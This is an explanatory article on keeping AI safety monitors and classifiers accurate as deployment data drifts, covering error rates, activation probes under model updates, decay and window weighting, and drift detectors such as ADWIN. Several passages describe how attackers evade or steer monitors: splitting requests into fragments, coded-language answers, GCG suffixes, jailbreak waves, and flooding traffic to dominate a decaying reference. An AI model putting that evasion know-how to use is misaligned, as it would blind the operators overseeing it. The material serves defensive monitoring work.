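# Updating AI monitors and classifiers as deployment data drifts

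## What a monitor learns from deployment data and how that data drifts

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and raises an alarm when it finds something its operators want to stop or review. Many monitors use a classifier, a model that gives each item a score or a label such as harmful or benign. Developers train the classifier on examples from before deployment, but the data keeps changing afterward as users bring new tasks, attackers try new tricks, and companies replace the model being monitored. This change is called drift. Operators update the monitor in response, but an update can also cause new problems.

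### A monitor that screens prompts

A chatbot's operator can run every prompt through a classifier before the chatbot answers. The classifier gives higher scores to prompts that look more like attacks, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score reaches a set threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a similar system that also reads the replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system ran on live traffic alongside the real service. A first classifier that uses little compute read everything and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second that uses more. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

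Two error rates describe such a monitor. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Suppose 1,000,000 prompts arrive, 100 of them attacks, and the monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 20%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

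Only 80 of the 1,080 alarms, about 7%, are for attacks. Overall accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the prompts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. To judge a classifier independently of any threshold, researchers use ROC-AUC (also AUROC or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

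### Parameters, threshold and reference

An update can change the classifier's parameters, its threshold or its reference. The parameters are numbers learned in training that determine how the classifier ranks prompts by score. The threshold determines how high a prompt must score to raise an alarm. The reference is the record of normal behaviour, such as the distribution of scores over the past month, with which the operator compares new data.

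Retraining a monitor's parameters usually requires labelled examples from deployment, including attacks, which are rare and expensive to label. Setting its threshold requires only benign prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) sets the threshold at the smallest score that at most 1% of a stored benign set reaches. With 1,000 stored prompts, that is roughly the tenth-highest score, and with a target of 0.1% the threshold would depend on a single prompt.

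A reference can work without labels. In the *MLDEMON* experiments on monitoring deployed classifiers, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) compared a classifier's latest 75 confidence scores with the previous 75 and treated a large difference as a sign of drift. Unlike a reference fixed by the operator, this one changes over time, because each new item moves both windows forward and recent data becomes the standard for later data.

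Some methods update both the classifier and the baseline used to detect drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that ranks input features by importance and raises an alarm when the ranks depart from a stored baseline. The method then retrains the classifier on the newest data and replaces the baseline, so later changes are measured against the new one.

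### What can change in the traffic

Write X for a prompt and Y for its right label. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as a change over time in the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of meeting a given prompt together with a given label. That distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Definitions of drift usually specify which factor changes and which stays the same. The definitions below follow *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020).

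*A change in the inputs*, or covariate shift, means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. People ask about different things, but any given prompt is as harmful as before. An OpenAI study found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 73% a year later, Gizmodo reported. In the same study, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% and information-seeking grew from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

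Lu and colleagues note that some authors call this kind of drift virtual, because the boundary between the classes does not move. It can still change the error rates. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a false positive rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a much harder one. If 1% of a service's prompts shifted from MMLU-like to GPQA-like chemistry questions and those rates carried over, the shift would add about 2,450 false alarms per million prompts to the 1,000 in the example. Missed attacks can also increase. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs to detect cyber misuse fail to generalise to long ones.

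*A change in the share of attacks*, or prior probability shift, means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Attacks become more or less common, but attacks and benign prompts each look the same as before. Suppose the 100 attacks in the example become 1,000. With both error rates unchanged, the monitor now catches 800 and still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so 44% of its alarms are for real attacks, up from 7%. A flagged prompt is now six times as likely to be an attack, though its text is no different. Souza and colleagues note more generally that where the two classes overlap, a change in P(Y) also changes P(Y | X), and with it the best guess for an ambiguous item.

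*A change in the right label for the same input* is called concept shift. In its simplest form, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For example, an operator may allow questions about a certain software flaw in March but prohibit them in June after a wave of break-ins. Shire and Kim note that successive releases of Llama Guard, a family of screening classifiers, changed the list of hazards to detect. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the term subconcept drift for changes that affect only part of the input space, as when an operator changes its policy on cyber questions and keeps the rest of the policy the same.

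A simple label change like this doesn't alter the prompts or the classifier's scores, so no method can detect it without labels, as Ginart and colleagues point out. They also warn that inputs can drift a long way without reducing the classifier's accuracy. A dashboard that tracks only inputs can therefore miss a real drop in accuracy or raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't changed.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that a change in one distribution nearly always brings a change in another, because the two factorisations have to agree. Terminology also varies. *Characterizing Concept Drift* records "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in P(Y | X), while Souza and colleagues use it only for a change in class shares.

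### Speed, return and intent

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one distribution abruptly replaces another, as when a website publishes a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safeguards) and thousands of people paste it in that evening. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist, and the new one makes up a growing share of the data. *CaDrift* (2026) and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) both distinguish gradual drift from incremental drift, in which the distribution itself moves in small steps, as when an attacker rewords the same request a little every week. In recurrent drift, an earlier state returns, as when exam season comes around again or new users rediscover an old jailbreak.

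Which of these an operator sees depends partly on the size of the data window. Souza and colleagues observe that a large window can blend distributions that smaller windows would show as distinct, while a small window may contain too few items to show anything. If a million prompts include 100 attacks, a window of 10,000 prompts contains one attack on average.

These categories don't distinguish changes by who caused them. Cabrera Martin and colleagues illustrate gradual drift with fraudsters who adapt their techniques over months, and recurring drift with the spike in fraud during the shopping season. The cause matters a great deal for a safety monitor. Honest drift happens for reasons unrelated to the monitor, as when students start asking harder chemistry questions. Adversarial drift is change that someone causes on purpose to alter what the monitor accepts.

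Attackers already adapt to fixed defences. Cunningham and colleagues describe two families of attack on the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers, one that splits a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments and one that has the chatbot answer in coded language. They responded with a new kind of classifier that reads each answer together with its question. Attackers can also influence a monitor that updates from its own traffic, because their prompts become part of the data the operator uses to compute the next threshold, reference or set of parameters.

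### Replacing the watched model

The data can also drift because the chatbot changes, even if its users don't. Many recent monitors are linear probes, small classifiers that take as input the chatbot's activations (the numbers its network computes while it processes a text). When the developer fine-tunes or replaces the chatbot, the same prompt produces different activations, so the probe receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Classifiers that use only the text of a prompt don't have this problem.

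In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through two Qwen language models. For each comment they kept an embedding, the vector of activations at the last token, scaled to length one. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to pick out the toxic comments, froze it, and then disturbed the test embeddings by growing amounts to imitate later versions of the model. Disturbances below 0.01 did little harm. At 0.02, according to the abstract, ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%, the level of chance; the body of the paper gives 49.75% at 0.028. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, which would have given little warning to an operator tracking it, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 0.8.

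The experiment did not involve an actual model update, though. The disturbances were artificial, the only classifier was a logistic regression, and the paper lists the size of drift in real updates among its unknowns. The abstract also describes 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, which fits only the variant that shifts every embedding by the same vector of that length. In the variant with Gaussian noise, each of 896 coordinates gets its own random shift, and together these have a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which is a turn of roughly 31° in a different direction for every comment. The reported collapse under the common shift is hard to explain, because such a shift changes all linear scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their ranking, and so ROC-AUC, almost intact.

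Tests on real updates give a milder picture. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two models and applied twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's ROC-AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases; fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there, but the frozen probes were reading it along the wrong direction. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found hardly any loss when he moved probes from four base models to their chat and distilled successors. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, yet ROC-AUC on his main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Probe design may explain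 part of the disagreement. Duan pooled results over six fixed layers and four monitoring tasks, one of them far more fragile than the rest, while Tsatsos picked the best layer for a single task.

After a model update, a monitor's threshold can stop working even if the monitor still ranks prompts well. Shire and Kim froze a probe and a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, then tested them on 18 real model replacements. ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, but in 11 of the 18 cases the false positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A monitor can also start missing harmful prompts, which is harder to notice when false alarms fall at the same time. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and false alarms fell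 too. In the nine cases of their first phase, Shire and Kim returned the false positive rate to its target by resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts, without changing the classifier's parameters.

### The conflict in every update

Stored benign prompts suffice for that repair because the users had not changed. When the traffic itself drifts, the operator has to learn from that traffic, and an update must take in what is new, retain what still matters, and prevent monitored users from steering the result. These aims conflict. Last week's prompts may include ten examples of a new jailbreak and none of one that circulated in spring, so a classifier trained only on last week's prompts learns to detect the new attack but may stop detecting the old one. Training on every prompt since launch at equal weight protects against the old attack, but the ten new examples then have almost no influence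 among millions. Some prompts also come from people who want to change the monitor in their favour, and they can send as many as their accounts allow.

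## Weighting old and new observations: windows, exponential decay and full history

Cumulative retraining uses every prompt since launch at equal weight. A sliding window uses only the latest W observations, also at equal weight. Exponential decay keeps every observation, but each new arrival multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a constant λ slightly below 1. An operator can use any of the three to train a classifier, set a threshold or maintain a reference.

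### Three weightings of the same past

Take the mean score of benign prompts, which an operator might keep as a reference. Write xₜ for the newest score, mₜ for the average after it arrives, and a = 1 − λ for the update fraction. A decaying average needs only the previous average and the new score:

mₜ = λ·mₜ₋₁ + a·xₜ = mₜ₋₁ + a·(xₜ − mₜ₋₁)

If a is 0.01, each new score moves the average 1% of the way toward that score. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a score that is k steps old the weight a·λᵏ. For independent scores with standard deviation σ, the three weightings compare as follows:

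| | Weight of a score k steps old | Average age | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, t scores so far | 1/t | (t − 1)/2 | σ²/t |
| Sliding window of W scores | 1/W if k < W, otherwise 0 | (W − 1)/2 | σ²/W |
| Exponential decay | a·λᵏ | (1 − a)/a | σ²·a/(2 − a) |

The half-life h is the number of steps a weight takes to halve. Solving λʰ = 1/2 gives h = ln 2 / (−ln λ), or about 0.69/a. For a = 0.01, that is 69 observations.

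The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average. For exponential decay it is (2 − a)/a, or about 2/a, so a = 0.01 corresponds to 199 observations. Some papers give half that. *QueryMarket* (2026), on buying labels for a model that learns online, defines the effective memory as 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 here. This is the sum 1 + λ + λ² + …, the total weight when the newest observation counts as 1. Both numbers are correct, but an operator who confuses them will misjudge the monitor's memory by a factor of two. A similar mistake is possible with *Incremental Roseland* (2026), which updates a compact description of a dataset batch by batch. Its forgetting factor f is squared in the weights, so f = 0.95 means λ ≈ 0.90. With batches of 5,000 points, this gives a window of about 51,000 points.

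A decaying average also needs care at the start, because after t steps its weights add up to only 1 − λᵗ. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with λ = 1/2, where the first four observations have weights of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, a total of 15/16. The recursive formula gives the remaining 1/16 to the starting value the operator chose. Dividing every weight by 1 − λᵗ removes the starting value's influence, and *Decentralized Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data via Temporal Weighting* (2026) includes this correction in its weights.

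A sliding window has to store its last W observations so that it can subtract each one as it leaves. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out that a monitored figure can jump when an old burst drops out of the window, even if nothing new has happened. A decaying average stores one number and changes smoothly.

*Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) shows that a new observation's influence shrinks as 1/t under cumulative weighting, where all observations count equally, but stays constant under decay. It also proves that the tracking error vanishes under equal weights but not under decay. This result doesn't justify keeping all the data, because the error is the distance to the best fit for the weighted past. If the data has drifted, an algorithm can match that fit perfectly and still be wrong about today's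 prompts.

### Decay in a classifier's training loss

A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows with its errors on the training examples. Exponential decay enters as a weight on each example:

total loss = Σ λ^(age of example) × loss on that example

*QueryMarket* trains its model with exponential decay, so an error on an example one half-life old counts half as much as the same error on a new one. In the earlier traffic example, with 100 attacks per million prompts, a half-life of 100,000 prompts gives an effective sample of about 289,000 prompts but only about 29 attacks.

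Weighting examples by age is a later idea than windows. *Experiments with Two Approaches for Tracking Drifting Concepts* (Koychev, 2007) describes a meeting-scheduling assistant that learned a user's habits from a window of recent examples, and later systems that deleted examples past a certain age. Koychev considered such abrupt forgetting unnatural and had proposed gradual forgetting in 2000. His weights fall in a straight line from 1 + k for the newest example in the window to 1 − k for the oldest, where k is between 0 and 1. Because the weights average 1, most learning algorithms need only multiply each example's count by its weight.

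Koychev compared a plain window with the same window under gradual forgetting, using three learning algorithms on four data streams. Gradual forgetting was significantly more accurate in nine of the twelve comparisons. The other three were all on the spam stream, the one most like a safety monitor's traffic. There, gradual forgetting made no difference for two algorithms and was worse for the third. The drift was artificial in every stream. Koychev created it in the spam data by sorting the emails by their number of capital letters and then hiding that feature from the classifier. He also chose each window length with knowledge of the whole stream, which an operator wouldn't have.

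If an algorithm can't use example weights, an operator can sample instead. *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian, 2018) describes a simple scheme that adds every new item to a training sample and, at each later step, keeps each stored item with a fixed probability. An item's chance of surviving then decays exponentially with age, and the operator retrains an ordinary classifier on the remaining items.

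### The trade-off between lag and noise

The best update fraction depends on how fast the scores drift and how noisy they are. Suppose the true mean score rises by v with each new prompt, and individual scores vary around it with standard deviation σ.

The decaying average describes the mean as it was (1 − a)/a prompts ago, so for small a it lags by about v/a. Its variance is about σ²·a/2. The expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance:

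squared error ≈ v²/a² + σ²·a/2

A larger a reduces the lag but lets in more noise. Setting the derivative, −2v²/a³ + σ²/2, to zero gives the best compromise:

a = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

If v = 0.001σ, the mean moves by one standard deviation every 1,000 prompts. The best a is about 0.016, which gives a half-life of 43 prompts. The average lags the mean by about 0.063σ. This lag adds 0.004σ² to the squared error and noise adds 0.008σ², for a total of about 0.012σ².

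For a sliding window, the lag is about vW/2 and the variance is σ²/W, so the squared error is about v²W²/4 + σ²/W. The best length is W = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3), or about 126 prompts, and the squared error is again about 0.012σ². The two methods have about the same error because a window of W = 2/a has almost the same average age and noise as the decaying average.

Weights that fall in a straight line to zero can do slightly better. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025), on making decisions from data whose distribution changes, finds that such weights, like Koychev's with k = 1, are optimal when drift grows linearly with age. Here too, minimising the squared error over all weightings with no negative weights gives a straight line, which reaches zero at about 182 prompts. Its error is 0.011σ², about 8% lower than for the other two.

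Choosing the wrong length raises the error much more than choosing the wrong shape. The squared error rises by 67% if a is half its best value and by 42% if a is double. Cumulative weighting fails under steady drift because its lag keeps growing. In this example, the cumulative average would be 5σ behind after 10,000 prompts.

Real traffic may drift far more slowly per prompt. If the mean takes a million prompts to move by one standard deviation, the best window is about 12,600 prompts and the squared error is about 0.00012σ². These figures assume that the drift rate is constant and known and that the scores are independent. When users send bursts of similar prompts, each prompt adds less information, so the best window is longer than the formula gives.

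### What learning theory adds

The derivation above is for a single average. Learning theorists have studied the same trade-off for classifiers, measuring drift by how far the distribution can move between consecutive examples.

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied drift in which the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs does not. Their algorithm uses only the most recent examples and picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them. It can keep the probability of a mistake below ε if the change per example is at most about ε²/d, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of a classifier family's flexibility equal to the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. They also proved that, for linear classifiers and one other common family, no algorithm can tolerate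 a change per example of more than a constant times ε²/d.

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, found that when the distribution of examples drifts, more data helps only up to a point. His upper bound on the error first falls as d/t, where d is the VC dimension of the class being learned and t is the number of examples. It then levels off at a value proportional to d^(2/3)·U^(1/2), where U is the rate of drift.

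These results allow more drift when some classifier in the family is always right. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) drops that assumption and requires only an error within ε of the best available classifier's. The tolerable drift then falls to about ε³/d, which is 20 times less than ε²/d when ε is 5%. Safety monitors belong in this harder case because reviewers disagree about labels and no simple classifier separates attacks perfectly.

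The reason for the cube is the same balance between noise and lag. If a classifier trains on the latest r examples, each from a distribution at most Δ away from the one before, its excess error is at most about

√(d/r) + r·Δ

leaving out constants. The first term is sampling error, which falls with more history, and the second is drift error, which grows with it. The best r is of the order (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error is of the order (d·Δ)^(1/3). *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) uses a window of that length and gets the same cube root for the average excess error. If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best history is a quarter as long and the error bound doubles. The best window for the drifting mean shrinks at the same rate, and the square root of its squared error also doubles.

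The bounds are too loose to predict a monitor's error. A linear probe that reads 896 activations has a VC dimension of 897. With Δ at one in a million, the best history length is about 96,000 labelled examples and each of the two terms is about 0.1. Together they allow an excess error of about 20 percentage points, and a monitor with that much excess error would be useless when one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. The formulas are more informative about how the error changes with drift and labelling.

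One such use is deciding how often to collect labels. If an operator labels one prompt in 1,000 instead of all of them, the distribution can move 1,000 times as far between labelled examples. The bound on the error then grows tenfold, and the best training set contains one-hundredth as many examples but covers a period ten times as long.

Several papers replace a fixed maximum drift per step with other assumptions. *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change* (Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni) considers changes that are rare but arbitrary, and changes that are small only on average. *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes* (Kuh, Petsche and Rivest) assumes an adversary moves the boundary, and shows that the average mistake rate depends on how fast the adversary may move it, though nobody sets such a limit for attackers in deployment.

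### Choosing the history length when the drift rate is unknown

All the formulas so far need the drift rate, which operators rarely know. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gave a method that adapts to unknown and changing rates, but its guarantee assumes that a perfect classifier exists at every moment. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed that assumption.

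Their algorithm starts from the newest example and repeatedly tries to double the number of examples it uses. At each step it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. If sampling noise could explain the difference between the two sets, doubling reduces the sampling error without adding much drift error, so the algorithm doubles r. Otherwise, it stops and returns r.

For classifiers, the two sets "differ" if some classifier in the family has a clearly different error rate on each. To measure this, the algorithm takes the latest 2r examples, flips the labels of the newer half, and trains a classifier on the result. If both halves follow the same labelling rule, the flipped labels contradict the others and the classifier does no better than chance, apart from overfitting. A change in labelling between the halves weakens this contradiction, so the classifier can fit both.

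Mazzetto and Upfal prove that this choice is as good, up to a constant factor, as the history length that would minimize the error bound if the drift were known. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Without drift, the algorithm keeps doubling the history length until it uses most of the data.

The adaptive algorithm can also do better than a fixed rule when data moves back and forth. In one of the paper's examples, the distribution changes by Δ at every step but always stays within Δ of the current one. A rule that assumes the changes add up would keep about Δ^(−2/3) examples, which is 100 for Δ = 0.001, and give an error bound on the order of 0.1. The adaptive algorithm can use much more history, which lowers the bound to the order of 0.001 if there is enough of it.

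But the method has serious practical limits. The comparison requires the best possible classifier at each step, which is hard to compute for many families of classifiers. A good approximation can work, with some loss of accuracy. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent and labeled. Because every example counts equally in the comparison, a change confined to one prompt in 10,000 can shift the measured difference by only about 0.0001. Sampling noise would hide a change that small until r reached at least 100 million. A later paper, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), estimates the sampling error from the data itself, which can tighten the guarantee, but it covers learning discrete distributions rather than classifiers.

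A more common approach is to try several decay rates on past data, training up to a certain week and testing on the next. *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian, 2019) reports experiments in which accuracy as a function of the decay rate tended to have a simple shape that suits automatic search. But these tests also become outdated. According to *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026), if a test from three years ago counts as much as one from last month, the guarantee for the chosen setting becomes worthless as the record grows. Giving more weight to the tests nearest to deployment reduces the part of the error caused by drift.

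### Measuring age in prompts or in hours

A half-life of one week is equivalent to a half-life of 168,000 prompts only while traffic stays constant at 1,000 prompts per hour.

Decay per prompt keeps the number of effective observations constant. If traffic doubles, the half-life drops from seven days to three and a half, so last week's prompts lose weight faster although they are no less relevant than before. Decay per hour keeps the half-life at seven days and doubles the number of effective observations. Hentschel and colleagues prefer time-based decay because users can understand it. They implement it by multiplying weights by e^(−c·s), where s is the time since the previous update and c is a rate the user sets. A rate of 0.058 per batch makes an item from 40 batches ago a tenth as likely to be in the sample as a new one.

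The drawback is that the sample size varies with traffic. Without a cap, the sample grows indefinitely if batches keep getting larger, and it shrinks if traffic dwindles. Hentschel and colleagues see some value in the shrinking, since an operator can tell from it that there isn't enough new data for retraining. Their most complex method caps the sample size while preserving the relative weights of old and new items.

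An attacker can change the traffic on purpose. Hentschel and colleagues warn that when age is counted in items, a large batch can flush out older data too early. Suppose an attacker sends 168,000 prompts in one hour, on top of the usual 1,000 an hour, to a monitor with a half-life of one week at normal traffic. The table gives the flood's share of the total weight at the end of that hour, and the share for a flood ten times as large:

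| | 168,000 prompts | 1,680,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Decay per prompt | 50% | 99.9% |
| Decay per hour, each prompt weighted by its age | 41% | 87% |
| Decay per hour, applied to hourly averages | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Switching from decay per prompt to decay per hour therefore does little by itself, because the flood outnumbers the older prompts even though they keep their weights. A cap on the sample size doesn't help either if it preserves relative weights, because the flood then takes the same share of a smaller sample. Decay per hour has an advantage when the operator has stored the examples. After the operator deletes the flood, the older examples remain at their proper weights, whereas a running average with decay per prompt has already lost them.

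The method in the last row limits the damage by reducing each hour to a single average before applying the decay, so an hour's influence doesn't depend on how many prompts it contains. This adds noise, because a quiet hour at night with ten prompts counts as much as a busy one with 10,000. An attacker can still influence the average by sending a moderate number of prompts in many different hours.

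### Is recent data always better?

Practitioners often take it for granted that newer data deserves more weight. Three cases test that assumption.

When the data doesn't drift, old observations are as useful as new ones, and any forgetting wastes information. The variance of a cumulative average keeps falling as σ²/t, while that of a decaying average with a = 0.016 never falls below about 0.008σ². After 10,000 prompts, the cumulative average has a variance of 0.0001σ², about 80 times smaller. *Incremental Roseland* recommends no forgetting for stationary data.

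*A sudden change.* Suppose the mean score is stable for 10,000 prompts and then jumps. Both the decaying average with a = 0.016 and the 126-prompt window adapt quickly, though in different ways:

| New prompts since the jump | Decay | Window | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 50% of the jump still missing | 66% | 99.6% |
| 126 | 13% | 0% | 98.8% |

The decaying average is closer for roughly the first 100 prompts because it gives the newest ones twice as much weight as the window does. After that the window is closer, because it drops the old data completely. Recent data is clearly better than the full history here, but discarding all old data at the moment of the jump can still be a mistake. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Adaptive Training Set Formation*, points out that there may be too little data after a change to train an accurate new classifier. An average has the same problem. If the jump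 is 0.2σ, the old average has a squared error of 0.04σ² and an average of n new prompts has one of σ²/n, so the new prompts alone are better only after the first 25.

Hentschel and colleagues tested a temporary change in class shares followed by a return to the original pattern. They generated points from 100 classes, the first 50 of which were five times as common as the rest, and classified each new point by its nearest neighbours in a sample of at most 1,000 earlier points. Ten batches into the test, the common and rare classes swapped frequencies, and after another ten they swapped back.

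After the first swap, the error rate rose from about 15% to roughly 40% for every method. With a sliding window or exponential decay, it recovered to about 13% within about six batches, while a uniform sample of the whole history did not adapt. When the old pattern returned, the window's error rose sharply again. By then, all 1,000 points in the window came from the unusual period, which had lasted ten batches of 100 points each. With exponential decay at the rate used in the test, about half of the sample still came from before that period. Overall, samples with decay tended to be more accurate and robust than the alternatives when old patterns came back, but the test used artificial data and an interruption of only ten batches.

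Exponential decay handles patterns that return yearly much worse. With a half-life of one week, prompts from last year's exam season have a weight of 2^(−52), which is effectively zero. To give them a tenth of the weight of today's prompts, an operator would need a half-life of nearly 16 weeks, which is too long to follow changes from week to week.

Weights that fall more slowly as observations age can soften this conflict. Brzeziński (2015), in *Block-Based and Online Ensembles for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, lists polynomial decay, with weights such as 1/age, alongside exponential and linear decay. With 1/age, a prompt from 52 weeks ago has about 2% of the weight of one from last week. Cormode, Shkapenyuk and colleagues (2009), in *Forward decay*, argue that exponential decay is common mainly because other functions are awkward to compute when age is measured back from the present.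 Exponential decay shrinks all stored weights by the same factor at each step, so one multiplication updates a total, whereas polynomial decay shrinks them at different rates, so the system must track every item's age.

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* states that favouring recent data is right when distributions keep moving further apart, but that when drift recurs, the right weights depend on the path the distributions take.

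The right weighting can also differ between parts of the same monitor. If exam season changes only which questions people ask, the labels on last year's examples are still correct, and there is little reason to discard them when training a classifier flexible enough to fit both seasons. However, a reference for normal traffic that averages over the whole year would make ordinary exam questions look abnormal. Last year's exam week would be a better reference for this year's than last month would, but a weighting that only declines with age can't give it more weight than the months in between.

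## Updating after a detected change, and moving the alarm threshold

Exponential decay and fixed windows discard old data at the same pace whether or not anything has changed. An operator can instead keep all the data until a statistical test finds a change, then drop old examples and retrain. The operator can also move the alarm threshold by a small step after each prompt, without testing for change.

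### ADWIN, a window that shrinks after a change

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, a method that sets the length of a sliding window from the data inside it. The operator gives it one number per prompt. The Python library documented in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN* uses 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean of the window is the classifier's recent accuracy. After each new number, ADWIN takes three steps:

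1. It adds the number to the window.
2. It splits the window at every possible point into an older and a newer part and compares their means.
3. If the two means differ by more than a limit ε at any split, it drops the older part and tests the rest again.

While accuracy is stable, the window keeps growing and its mean becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks to roughly the data that arrived since. The limit is

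ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ numbers, n = n₀ + n₁, and δ limits the probability of dropping data at any one step when nothing has changed. The n inside the logarithm compensates for testing many splits. *A Sysmon Incremental Learning System for Ransomware Analysis and Detection* (2025), which uses ADWIN in a malware detector, prints the formula with 4/δ in place of 4n/δ. That version detects smaller changes but more often drops data when nothing has changed.

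With δ = 0.002 and two halves of 500 prompts each, m is 250 and ε is about 0.17, so ADWIN detects only accuracy changes of more than about 17 percentage points. With halves of 5,000 prompts each, it detects changes of more than about 6 points.

ADWIN takes much longer to detect a small change than a large one. Suppose a classifier was wrong on 5% of the last 5,000 prompts. If its error rate jumps to 25%, ADWIN cuts the older prompts from its window after about 210 new ones, but if the rate rises only to 10%, it needs about 11,200. After the cut that follows the larger jump, the window holds little more than those 210 prompts, so the operator may have to collect more labels before retraining.

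The formula allows for the noisiest possible data, an error rate near 50%. When errors are rare, a bound that uses the measured variance is tighter. At an error rate near 1%, it lowers the smallest detectable change between two halves of 5,000 each from 6 percentage points to about 1.6. scikit-multiflow tracks the variance for each window.

Missed attacks are harder to track because attacks are rare. With 100 attacks per million prompts, an operator needs ten million prompts to collect 500 attacks for each half of the window. Even if reviewers found and labelled every attack, ADWIN with the basic formula would detect a rise in the false negative rate from 20% only if the new rate exceeded about 37%.

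### Labelled errors and unlabelled scores

A detector that tracks labelled errors measures what the operator cares about, so a correct alarm means the classifier's accuracy has changed. But it needs labels for all prompts or a random sample, and it can't react until they arrive. False alarms are also common. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) write that current detectors miss few real changes but still have high false positive rates. With a method like ADWIN, each false alarm discards data that was still valid.

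A detector that tracks the classifier's scores needs no labels and can react within a few dozen prompts. But like any signal without labels, it can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't changed, and it can miss a change in which labels are correct. It also misses attacks that the classifier scores like ordinary benign prompts.

### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a score-based detector on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models used as classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference of the same size, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the largest difference, at any score level, between the share of recent scores below that level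 and the share of reference scores below it. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a limit set on benign traffic.

Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. There were five kinds of shift:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in a mix of languages
- harmful text inside long contexts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- prompts ending in a suffix found by GCG, an automated search for token strings that fool a classifier

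With 20 random seeds and two window lengths, there were 800 cells in total. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came at or after the change and a parallel stream of benign prompts triggered no alarm.

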